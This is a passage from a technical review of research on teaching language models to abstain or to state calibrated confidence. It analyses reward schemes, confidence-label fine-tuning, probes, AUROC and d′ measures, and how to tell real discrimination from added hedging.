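*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question's difficulty, but leaves the threshold unchanged. If a share *p* of the attempts in a group are right, it derives a reward of 1 − 2*p* for abstaining, while an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Abstaining is still better only when *p* is below 0.5, as with the fixed reward, but the difference between the reward for abstaining and the average reward for an attempt doubles. In principle, this gives the model a stronger incentive to choose correctly between answering and abstaining, without making it hedge more.

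The measured benefit is small. The method had a higher abstention F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Two equally good methods would often produce a split like that by chance, and each result comes from one training run. Many of the benchmark's questions also have false premises or missing details, so nobody could answer them as written. Recognizing such questions is a different skill from recognizing one's own errors, so the scores can't show whether the model discriminates better between its right and wrong answers.

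### Varying the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with different abstention rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. In one set of runs, they trained Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning alone. In another, they first fine-tuned Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers.

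| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: accuracy of answers given | Granite after random labels: abstained | Granite: accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 61% | 3% | 40% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 6.5% | 64% | 21% | 49% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 67% | 73% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 41% | 82% | not reported | not reported |

The Granite results are close to Model D. Abstention rose from 3% to 73%, but the answers that remained were right about half the time or less, and the original model was right on 46.8% of questions without abstaining. The model had learned from random labels to decline sometimes, and a higher reward made it decline more often without teaching it which questions to decline. A model that withholds answers at random would face the same trade-off that Jha and colleagues describe between intellectual humility and the willingness to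 answer confidently.

Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered rose with its abstention rate, so its abstentions were informative. But the untrained model, given the option to say "I don't know", already abstained on 7.3% of questions and got 71% of the rest right. The versions trained with abstention rewards of −0.25 and 0 were less accurate than the untrained model, and the one trained with a reward of 0 also answered fewer questions. Only the version trained with a reward of 0.3 was more accurate, and it answered far fewer questions.

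Jha and colleagues don't report the untrained model's confidence, so the trained and untrained models can't be compared at the same coverage. Their test set has only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance. One of their measures, abstention recall, is the number of abstentions divided by the number of abstentions plus wrong answers, so the Granite model that abstained on every question scored 100%.

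They also tried to make the labels informative by assigning "I don't know" to questions that Granite had originally answered wrongly. On the medical questions, its abstention rate then stayed between 4% and 8% for every reward they tried. On math problems, abstention rose from 5% at a reward of −0.95 to 81% at −0.25, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 27% to 46%, which shows some discrimination. However, the original model got 49.6% of the math problems right when it answered all of them, so the training had also made the model much less accurate.

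### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed reward trains a model for only one threshold. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to work at any threshold, using a method they call explicit risk thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. They set the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes *t* the correct threshold. If the method works, a user can choose a stricter or looser threshold without retraining the model.

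On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the model gave fewer wrong answers as training progressed, but it abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. Even at *t* = 0, where errors carry no penalty, it declined so many questions that its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained only for correctness.

The near-zero SNR gain is weak evidence about discrimination, because a model that declines the same questions at every threshold has an SNR gain of zero however well it chose those questions. The result shows that the model ignored the requested threshold. Testing whether its abstentions separated right answers from wrong ones would require grading the answers it withheld.

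#### Why the model ignored the threshold

Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noisy training across many thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two more specific problems and proposes a fix called RLEC.

One problem is that GRPO scales rewards by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, this division removes any effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's scaled score is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In groups like this, answering becomes more likely only if it is right more than half the time, so training pushes the model toward a threshold of 0.5 regardless of the prompt.

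Some information about the penalty remains only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. RLEC therefore keeps the subtraction but drops the division.

The other problem is that the penalty for a wrong answer has no upper limit. It is 9 for a threshold of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC multiplies all rewards for a prompt with threshold *p* by (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*</sup>. The threshold stays the same because the rewards for right and wrong answers are scaled by the same factor. With *b* = 1, a right answer earns 1 − *p* and a wrong one −*p*. During training, *b* rises steadily from 0 to 1, so rewards differ strongly between thresholds at first and updates are more stable later.

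Their experiments mostly support this explanation. When they restored the division, the abstention rates for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly coincided again. But the rates also nearly coincided when they left out the division and fixed *b* at 1 from the start, so removing the division isn't enough to separate them. The division also doesn't always make a model unresponsive to the reward. Wei and colleagues used it, and their separately trained models still abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher. Each model's reward for abstaining stayed fixed throughout training, so a weak signal could build up without the model having to connect it to a number in the prompt.

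#### What RLEC's abstentions reveal

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 math and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

| Requested threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
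| 0.1 | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10% | 49% |

If the averages pool all questions and the model's answers don't otherwise change, the stricter threshold withheld answers to another 30% of the questions. About 14 points of that were right answers and 16 points were wrong, so the additional withheld answers would have been right roughly 46% of the time. Answers withheld at random from those given at 0.1 would have been right 68% of the time, so the model's choice of which answers to withhold reflected real information about its errors.

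RLEC's training also includes prompts with a threshold of 0, which makes it easy to have the model answer every question. At that setting, it got 57.4% of the pooled questions right. Based on that accuracy, we get a d′ of about 1.5 at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.3 at 0.9. Changing the threshold in the prompt greatly changes how much the model hedges but has little effect on its discrimination, as we would expect if the model moves along a single curve.

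Both d′ values are probably too high as measures of discrimination within a subject, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. At a threshold of 0, the model got 92% of grade-school math problems right but only 4.75% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified. Abstaining more on the harder benchmarks could explain part of the rise in accuracy, even if the model couldn't separate right from wrong answers within any one benchmark.

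The results for individual benchmarks are mixed. On two years of AIME problems, He and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses at each setting. Raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. Differences between benchmarks can't explain this result, though the model may partly have been recognizing which problems were hard.

On SimpleQA-Verified, abstaining helped much less. The model's accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 0.381. If it fell short at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the answers it gave were right only about 8% of the time on average. Its net score, which subtracts a penalty for wrong answers, was −0.107, compared with −0.213 for a model trained only for correctness. But the model trained only for correctness would have roughly matched that score by withholding half of its answers at random.

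The study also compares RLEC with RLCR, the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, on a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. For RLCR, He and colleagues withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the requested threshold. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy when they answered every question, and their risk–coverage curves were similar. RLEC was slightly better with all questions pooled, and RLCR was slightly better when each benchmark counted equally. RLEC's clearer advantage was that it could reach lower coverage than RLCR's stated confidence allowed.

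So an abstention reward with a varying threshold can produce about as much discrimination as a confidence reward. But the curves don't include the starting model's confidence or the answer probabilities of the model trained only for correctness. Without one of these baselines, we can't tell how much discrimination either kind of training added.

### When abstention doesn't follow confidence

The threshold derivation assumes that a model abstains when its chance of being right is low. But a model can have informative confidence and still decide poorly when to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence fairly closely, but Moon found that small models hardly responded to the threshold in the prompt. Explicit risk thresholding failed, which shows that training with a matching reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to use its confidence well.

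*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) took questions on which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had abstained, sampled more responses to each, and graded those that gave an answer. These answers were mostly wrong on many questions, but they were right more than half the time on some and almost always right on a few. The model was therefore declining some questions it could often answer correctly. The test leaves out questions on which every further response abstained, so it probably overstates how often this happens.

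Their training method rewards abstaining more when the other answers to the same question are mostly wrong. It also penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the model assigned high probability to their words. They report that this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 30.8%, but they measured ECE only on the answers the model gave. Abstaining can lower ECE without changing the model's confidence in any answer. If Model A withholds its 30 less confident answers, its ECE falls from 0.32 to 0.26, although it remains just as overconfident in the other 70. Their other main measures use counts of right, wrong and withheld answers. To separate better confidence from more abstention, they would need to make both models answer every question, grade the answers, and compare how well each model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

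Another check of confidence, by Wei and colleagues, has a similar problem. They grouped responses by the model's confidence in its output and found that TruthRL gave fewer confident wrong answers and was more confident when it abstained. But high confidence in the response "I don't know" is confidence in declining, and it doesn't show the model's estimate of the chance that its best answer is right, which is the number it should compare with the threshold.

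Abstention training could improve a model's decisions about when to abstain without improving its stated confidence, or the reverse, so a study should measure the two separately, on the same forced answers. Suppose Model C keeps its stated confidences but abstains on 40 questions at random. The AUROC of its confidence is still 0.75, but its abstentions have a d′ of zero. A user could fix this by ignoring the model's decisions and withholding its low-confidence answers. If the model instead abstained on the 40 questions it was most likely to get wrong but stated 90% confidence in every forced answer, its decisions would be useful, but its stated confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

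## Does training on confidence labels add self-knowledge or expose what the model already encodes?

In supervised confidence training, researchers attach a target confidence to each of a model's answers, then fine-tune the model to write the answer and the target together. A confidence reward, by contrast, scores the confidence the model stated without providing a target. Because researchers build the targets themselves, we can trace the information in them. This helps show whether a gain in discrimination comes from new information about the model's errors or from better reporting of information the model already encoded.

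### From agreement to a target confidence

The confidence labels usually come from the model's own behavior. If a model answers the same question ten times with random sampling, its answers often differ. The share that matches the most common answer is the model's agreement with itself. Agreement tends to be higher on questions the model gets right, so it can serve as a confidence score, but measuring it takes ten responses per question. Training on agreement lets the model give a similar score in a single response.

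Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, build each training example in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers and keep the most common one as the answer to imitate.
2. Compute the agreement.
3. Replace the agreement with the accuracy of all questions that have the same agreement. In their illustration, an agreement of 0.8 becomes a target of 0.35, because the model often repeats wrong answers.
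4. Add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the model doesn't just memorize a few values.

If accuracy rises with agreement, step 3 is an increasing remapping, like the one in the recalibrated baseline, so it can't improve the ranking. It is also the only step that uses the answer key, and it uses only averages over many questions. The targets therefore contain almost no information about a particular answer beyond what was already in the model's own samples.

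Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the confidence target is as high as it would be for a right answer given ten times.

### Better ranking at the same accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. They used exam questions from MMLU-Pro, grade-school math problems from GSM8K and trivia questions from TriviaQA, and tested each model on other questions from the dataset it had trained on. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average (95% interval 0.14 to 0.20), while its accuracy rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

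| Model and dataset | AUROC, stated before | AUROC, stated after | AUROC, agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

(The last column grades the original model's most common answer, while the others grade the single answer that came with the stated confidence.)

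ECE fell by 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini, but it could have fallen that much without the model distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The model got 30% of the MMLU-Pro test questions right, so stating 0.30 confidence every time would have cut its ECE on them from 0.61 to about zero. The researchers had also removed many questions with perfect agreement, which lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 54% to 31% and made the original model look more overconfident than it was on the full dataset.

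The rise in AUROC can't come from lower confidence alone. Ties partly explain the low starting values, because both models clustered their confidence at numbers such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. But the gain didn't depend on a very fine scale. When Steyvers and colleagues left out the random noise in step 4, GPT-4.1-mini wrote only 12 distinct values on TriviaQA, down from 81, and its average AUROC across the datasets was 0.77, compared with 0.76 with the noise.

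#### Training without an answer key

In another experiment, they left out step 3, so the model trained on its raw agreement and the targets included no grades. ECE was 0.27 higher, but AUROC barely changed, so nearly all the gain in discrimination could come from the model's own samples. This is the best evidence in these studies that training can improve discrimination by exposing what a model already encodes.

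The table fits this explanation. In five of the six rows, the trained model's confidence ranks answers less well than the agreement it learned from. Drawing ten samples would have given a ranking at least as good without training. The change resembles the one from Model A to Model E, where the model's output began to reflect a distinction the model already encoded.

### New subjects and a different task

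GPT-4.1-mini's gains were smaller on subjects it hadn't trained on. Using all three training datasets raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), from 0.71 to 0.75 on MetaMedQA (medicine) and from 0.58 to 0.63 on LegalBench (law). On TruthfulQA, ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 even though discrimination improved.

Training on a single dataset transferred less well. A version trained only on math had a lower AUROC on trivia than the original, 0.71 compared with 0.75. A version trained only on trivia had a higher AUROC on math, 0.63 compared with 0.53, but its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%. Its new errors may have been easy to spot, which would raise AUROC.

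Steyvers and colleagues also gave the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. For training, the right choice was the question with higher agreement. Training on these comparisons made the model better at them, but it didn't reliably improve the confidence that the model stated for single answers. Training on stated confidence didn't reliably improve the comparisons either. On new subjects, comparison training changed the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence by −0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.01).

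If training had given the model a general ability to detect its own errors, we would expect it to improve both at rating its confidence in a single answer and at comparing two questions. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training could still have exposed an existing signal, because the model might have to learn separately how to turn that signal into a number and into a choice. The tasks also give the model different information, since it rates an answer after writing it but compares two questions before answering either.

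The separation between the two tasks isn't complete. On MMLU-Pro, one of the training datasets, comparison training raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.60. For both models, the average AUROC on new subjects was 0.03 higher after training on both tasks than after training on stated confidence alone. But Llama was worse at comparisons after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone.

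### When nearly all the labels are high

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. He pre-registered the experiment by posting his hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the results. The original model wrote near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554.

Cacioli also sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions, but his labels depend on how many of the ten were right. They run from 5% if none were right to 95% if all were. He calls this self-consistency, but unlike agreement among the answers, it requires knowing the correct answer to every question. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly but the label is 5%.

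This difference also explains the paper's surprising AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. The number of right answers in ten attempts almost determines whether another attempt will be right, but counting them requires knowing the correct answer. The 0.999 therefore doesn't measure what Gemma encodes, and the paper's estimate that training recovered about 77.5% of the signal isn't informative.

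The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, of which 963 had the top label of 95%. The filter removed all 729 questions labeled 5%, which the model had never answered correctly. A model trained on the remaining questions could do well by writing 95% every time, and Gemma wrote it almost every time. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the decision rules called for stopping.

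Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now gave 5% confidence on 494 test questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, so its confidence discriminated well but was too extreme at both ends. The earlier failure shows that a model can't learn when to give low confidence from examples that nearly all have high-confidence labels.

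#### Shuffled labels

Gemma went from almost never expressing doubt to expressing it on half of the questions. To test whether the doubt was informative, Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels. This copy could learn how often to write 5%, but not on which questions, and its AUROC was 0.501, about chance.

A shuffled-label control is a good test of whether a model merely hedges more, and it rules out several other explanations for a gain. Learning the response format, fine-tuning on the same answers, and writing low confidence more often should all affect the copy trained on shuffled labels too. But the paper doesn't report how often that copy wrote low confidence, so it may have hedged less than the copy trained on the real labels.

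Shuffling the confidence labels can't establish whether the model gained information from training or learned to report what it already had. Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and any signal inside the model, but it also destroys the information that the answer key put into the labels, so both explanations predict an AUROC of about 0.5.

#### The lost accuracy

Gemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the exploratory run, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main reason, because accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the filtered run, which had none. New errors that the model could easily spot may have raised AUROC, but probably not by much. If the model had gotten 75 questions wrong that it used to get right, given each of them 5% confidence, and kept its other answers the same, its AUROC without those questions would still be about 0.75.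 The true effect could be larger if many other answers switched between right and wrong and the switches canceled out.

The results on MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, are harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much, and Cacioli suggests that a more concise answer format may partly explain the increase. The shuffled copy doesn't help resolve the question, because the software could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 responses.

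This is a single-author preprint on one model with one training seed, and Cacioli changed the method after seeing it fail. The paper also gives the rise in AUROC as 0.168 alongside the confidence interval, but the two AUROCs differ by 0.220. Cacioli calls the result exploratory and says it needs replication.

### A wider gap in confidence without better separation

Training can change a model's confidence in right and wrong answers without making the two easier to tell apart. A fine-tuning experiment in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, another single-author preprint by Cacioli, may be an example. He trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 651 science questions to raise its confidence in right answers. He trained other copies on the same number of questions, either from all subjects or from geography alone.

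Confidence here was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, rather than a number the model wrote. On science questions, the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′, the signal-detection measure of discrimination, fell from 0.663 to 0.544. The results supported none of the four registered hypotheses.

If the distance between the two hills' centers doubles and both hills also become twice as wide, their overlap stays the same. A wider gap in average confidence therefore doesn't by itself show better discrimination.

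The experiment doesn't show that training had no effect, either. Compared with training on all subjects, training on science changed meta-d′ by −0.041, with a 95% interval from −0.460 to 0.422. The upper end of that interval would be a gain of well over half the original model's meta-d′. After the science training, meta-d′ also rose from 0.339 to 0.662 in history and fell from 0.862 to 0.588 in arts. The training targeted neither subject, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Meta-d′ also assumes two options, so it is a poor fit for open trivia questions. AUROC would have been a better check, but the results for the trained models don't include it.

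Cacioli blames the choice of subject. He picked science because it looked like the model's weakest subject at reduced numerical precision, but it no longer looked weak at the higher precision he used to test the trained models.

### A thousand graded questions

Agreement among a model's answers can be measured without an answer key, but it doesn't reveal errors the model repeats. Correctness labels do, though they cost more to collect. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called EliCal, which trains the model first on agreement for more than 560,000 questions, then on the share of right answers for 1,000 of them.

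The confidence doesn't appear in the model's text. A small added layer reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and outputs a number before the model answers. The original model still writes the answers, so every method below ranks exactly the same right and wrong answers. These are average results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of factual questions:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
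|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.672 | 0.37 |
| Thermometer, a form of temperature scaling | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| Agreement of sampled answers | 0.736 | 0.16 |
| Training on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.13 |
| Training on 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.15 |
| EliCal (agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels) | 0.844 | 0.05 |

Ni and colleagues compared EliCal with training on correctness labels alone, using different numbers of labels. They report that ECE was similarly low for both in most cases, but AUROC was clearly worse without the agreement stage when labels were scarce. They attribute this to a model with few labels learning roughly how often it is right, but not which questions it gets right. The contrast is less clear at 1,000 labels, where ECE was also worse without the agreement stage, at 0.15 compared with 0.05.

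Temperature scaling is a clearer case of hedging. Its ECE of 0.06 is almost as good as EliCal's, but it has the lowest AUROC in the table. Ni and colleagues found that methods of this kind mostly used temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions to near the model's overall accuracy.

The row for training only on agreement matches what Steyvers and colleagues found. The trained layer ranked answers almost as well as the agreement it learned from, using one pass instead of twenty samples. It can even do slightly better when the labels are noisy. With only two samples per question, agreement had an AUROC of 0.680 and the layer trained on it had 0.707, presumably because errors in individual labels average out over many questions. A model can therefore outperform its training labels while learning only what more samples would have revealed. This might also be why GPT-4.1-mini's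 stated confidence did better than agreement on TriviaQA.

#### What correctness labels added

EliCal's AUROC is 0.108 higher than that of agreement, so correctness labels contributed something that agreement missed. With correctness labels for all the training questions, AUROC reached about 0.86. (These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Ni and colleagues used the same test sets to choose which saved version of each trained model to keep.)

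The size of the gain depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Agreement | 1,000 correctness labels only | EliCal | All correctness labels, no agreement stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.688 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.554 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.840 |
| ParaRel | 0.629 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.881 |

On TriviaQA, agreement was so informative that even the full set of labels didn't improve on it. On the other two datasets, agreement was little better than chance or only modestly informative, and a thousand labels spread over all five datasets did much better.

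The labels may have taught the layer which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong. ParaRel's questions, for example, come from templates, so learning the model's success rate on each template would raise AUROC. The layer would then be estimating question difficulty. It can't detect that a particular answer is wrong, because it never sees an answer. EliCal also did well on five datasets it hadn't trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.845 compared with 0.702 for agreement, so the layer had learned more than the success rates of particular templates. However, most of the questions in both groups of datasets come from Wikipedia and have a similar format.

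### What Gemma encoded before training

To judge whether training exposes an existing signal, researchers need to measure that signal in the original model. Cacioli's Gemma study measures it with the entropy of the answer's first token and with a linear probe. The entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one word or word piece. The probe is trained to predict from the model's activations whether the model's answer is right.

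| Confidence score for Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.554 |
| First-token entropy, before training | 0.701 |
| Probe of the last layer, before training | 0.805 |
| Probe of the middle layer, before training | 0.837 |
| Stated, after training on all labels | 0.774 |

Computing entropy requires no graded answers, so its 0.701 shows that the original model contained much more information about its errors than its stated confidence conveyed. The same was true of the reinforcement-learning model on HotpotQA, whose answer probabilities ranked answers at least as well as RLCR's stated confidence did.

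The probe's 0.837 is the best result from six combinations of layer and position, while its 0.805 comes from the combination that Cacioli treats as primary. The probe was also trained on grades for the same 2,000 questions used to train the model, so some of its AUROC may come from learned associations between topics and errors rather than from a signal of doubt that the model itself uses.

By a rough estimate, the trained model discriminates between right and wrong answers about as well as the probe, despite its lower AUROC (0.774 against 0.837). The trained model almost always wrote one of two confidence values, so about 35% of its pairs of a right and a wrong answer tied, while the probe's scores can rank nearly every pair. If the probe's scores followed two normal curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, splitting them into two levels at the midpoint between the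 curves would lower its AUROC to about 0.76, close to the trained model's 0.774.

A simple classifier that read the untouched model's internal states, trained on the same 2,000 graded questions, therefore performed about as well as fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning only needed to connect existing internal signals to the confidence number the model writes.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, provide similar evidence without training a probe. They asked the untrained Gemma 3 4B whether its own answer was correct, then divided the probability it gave to "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". On TriviaQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.775, almost the same as stated confidence after Cacioli's training. The questions and prompts differed, so the match could be partly a coincidence. Without the division, the AUROC was only 0.520, so the result depended heavily on how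 the signal was read out.

### Better reporting or new information

The evidence that training exposes what a model already encodes is strongest when the model is trained on agreement among its sampled answers. The training targets don't indicate which answers are correct, the trained model usually separates right answers from wrong ones no better than agreement does, and signals in the untrained model can match what training achieves. If training only improves reporting, its benefit is limited by what the model already encodes. It would still help people who see only the model's text and can't sample ten answers or read its activations.

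The main evidence that training adds information comes from work with correctness labels. EliCal did much better than agreement on datasets where agreement failed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on judging its own answers. Its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.829 to 0.908, while its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The starting AUROC was already based on yes-or-no probabilities, so the gain can't be explained by a baseline model that wrote 95% almost every time. But a probe trained on the same data might also have reached an AUROC of 0.908 using the original model's activations.

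Probing the model before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train equally powerful probes on both versions' activations, using the same graded answers. If training only improves reporting, the two probes should predict correctness about equally well, even though stated confidence improves. If training adds information, the probe of the trained model should do better. A gain for a linear probe alone wouldn't be conclusive, because training might only have put existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

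Another test would use only questions on which the original model gives the same answer in all ten samples, because agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones there. If training on agreement alone made the model less confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones, it must have exposed a signal that sampling doesn't reveal. If only training on correctness labels did this, and no probe of the original model could separate the same answers, that would suggest the labels added information. That information would count as self-knowledge only if a different model trained on the same labels couldn't do equally well by recognizing hard questions. None of these studies reports results for this group of questions.

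## Which experiment separates better discrimination from more hedging?

The core experiment tests a model on the same questions before and after calibration training, grading each answer and recording the model's confidence in it. Most of the comparisons reuse those outputs, so the control runs are the main extra work.

1. Fix the test questions before training. Draw them from several datasets, include a subject that the training data doesn't cover, and set aside a separate batch for fitting remappings. Also write down the main comparison and the smallest gain that would matter. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever dataset or measure happened to improve.
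2. Make both models answer every question. This forced-answer pass supplies grades for answers a model would otherwise withhold. Run the models again with abstention allowed, to learn which questions each declines. For reinforcement learning, add a model trained on the same data with a correctness-only reward, because better answers alone can change AUROC.
3. Collect confidence in the same format, with the same scale, prompt and room for reasoning. Also record a signal that the starting model doesn't write down, such as its answer probabilities or the agreement among ten sampled answers. A trained model that only matches this signal may just be reporting it.
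4. Compute AUROC within each dataset, then average. A model then gets no credit for telling an easy dataset from a hard one.
5. Compare selective risk at matched coverage. Let the starting model withhold its least confident answers until it answers as many questions as the trained model chose to. Any difference then comes from which answers each model withholds.
6. Remap both models' confidence using the batch from step 1, then compare Brier scores. The recalibrated baseline shows how much of the improvement was available without training.
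7. Have both models rate both sets of answers. New errors that are easy to spot can't produce a gain when both models judge the same errors.
8. Train a control copy on shuffled confidence labels. If its AUROC rises too, the labels' information about individual answers isn't the cause.
9. Repeat the training with other random seeds, and test every copy on the unseen subject. One run may have been lucky, and a gain limited to the training subjects may reflect learned patterns of difficulty.

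Supervised training allows a simpler alternative to step 7. In his Gemma study, Cacioli proposes training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and then state its confidence. If the copying works, accuracy can't change, and both AUROCs are computed on the same errors.

A confidence reward has no labels to shuffle, so step 8 needs a different control. Researchers could score each stated confidence against the grade of a random answer to another question, while still rewarding the model for answering correctly. The model would then do best by always stating its average accuracy. A stricter control uses the grade of another response to the same question. A model trained this way can learn how hard each question is, but the reward never compares its confidence with the grade of the answer it gave. Researchers can conclude that a normally trained model learned more than question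 difficulty only if it discriminates better than this control.

### Does a ban on abstaining change the answers?

When forced to answer, a model trained to abstain may perform below its ability, because it has had little practice attempting the questions it declines.

The first check uses questions the model answers even when it may abstain. The model answers them twice with abstention allowed and once with abstention banned. If the two ordinary runs agree on 90% of answers and the forced run agrees with them on 89%, the ban had little effect. If the forced run agrees on only 75%, the ban changed the answers, and the forced grades are a poor guide to what the model would normally say.

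When a trained model declines a question, it gives no voluntary answer to compare with its forced one, but the starting model's answer offers a rough reference. Suppose the trained model answers 700 of 1,000 questions, 560 of them correctly, and declines 300. When forced to answer those 300, it gets 60 right, while the starting model got 105 right. Training may have erased some knowledge, or the forced answers may be worse than the trained model could give.

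| Right answers assumed among the 300 | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63% | 10% | 1.64 |
| 105 | 58% | 16% | 1.21 |

The choice changes d′ by 0.43, which could easily exceed the effect of training. A careful study would report both figures and try to narrow the gap by forcing answers in other ways. It could remove the abstain option from multiple-choice questions, tell the model that errors carry no penalty, or begin the reply with "The answer is" for the model to complete. If one of these raises accuracy on the declined questions from 20% to 35%, the original forced pass underestimated how accurately the model could answer them.

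### How large a difference could be chance?

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. For an AUROC of *A*, measured on *R* right and *W* wrong answers, it is

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*R* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*W* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*RW*)}.

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), and find that the shape of the confidence distributions makes little difference. The formula assumes few ties, so it gives only a rough estimate for a model that uses a handful of confidence values.

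With 600 right answers, 400 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70, *Q*₁ is 0.538, *Q*₂ is 0.576 and the standard error is 0.016. The difference between two such independent measurements has a standard error of 0.023, so its 95% interval is about ±0.045. An apparent gain of 0.02 could therefore easily be due to chance.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of answers of the rarer kind, right or wrong. If the model got 950 of the 1,000 questions right, the standard error would double to 0.033, because there would be only 50 wrong answers. Results on single datasets are noisy for the same reason. If the 1,000 questions came from five equal datasets, the AUROC on one of them would have to change by about 0.10 to be distinguishable from chance, although the average over all five would be about as precise as before.

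For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 with a one-sided test, Hanley and McNeil's sample-size table lists 652 right and 652 wrong answers per model. Detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.72 takes about 10,000 questions per model, assuming 60% accuracy and the more usual two-sided test. These figures assume that each model answers different questions, and Hanley and McNeil warn against using their table when both models are tested on the same cases.

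### Testing both models on the same questions

A test may happen to contain many questions that invite confident mistakes. That lowers the AUROC of both models, and much of the effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this:

1. Draw questions at random from each dataset, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each question drawn, keep both models' answers, grades and confidences together.
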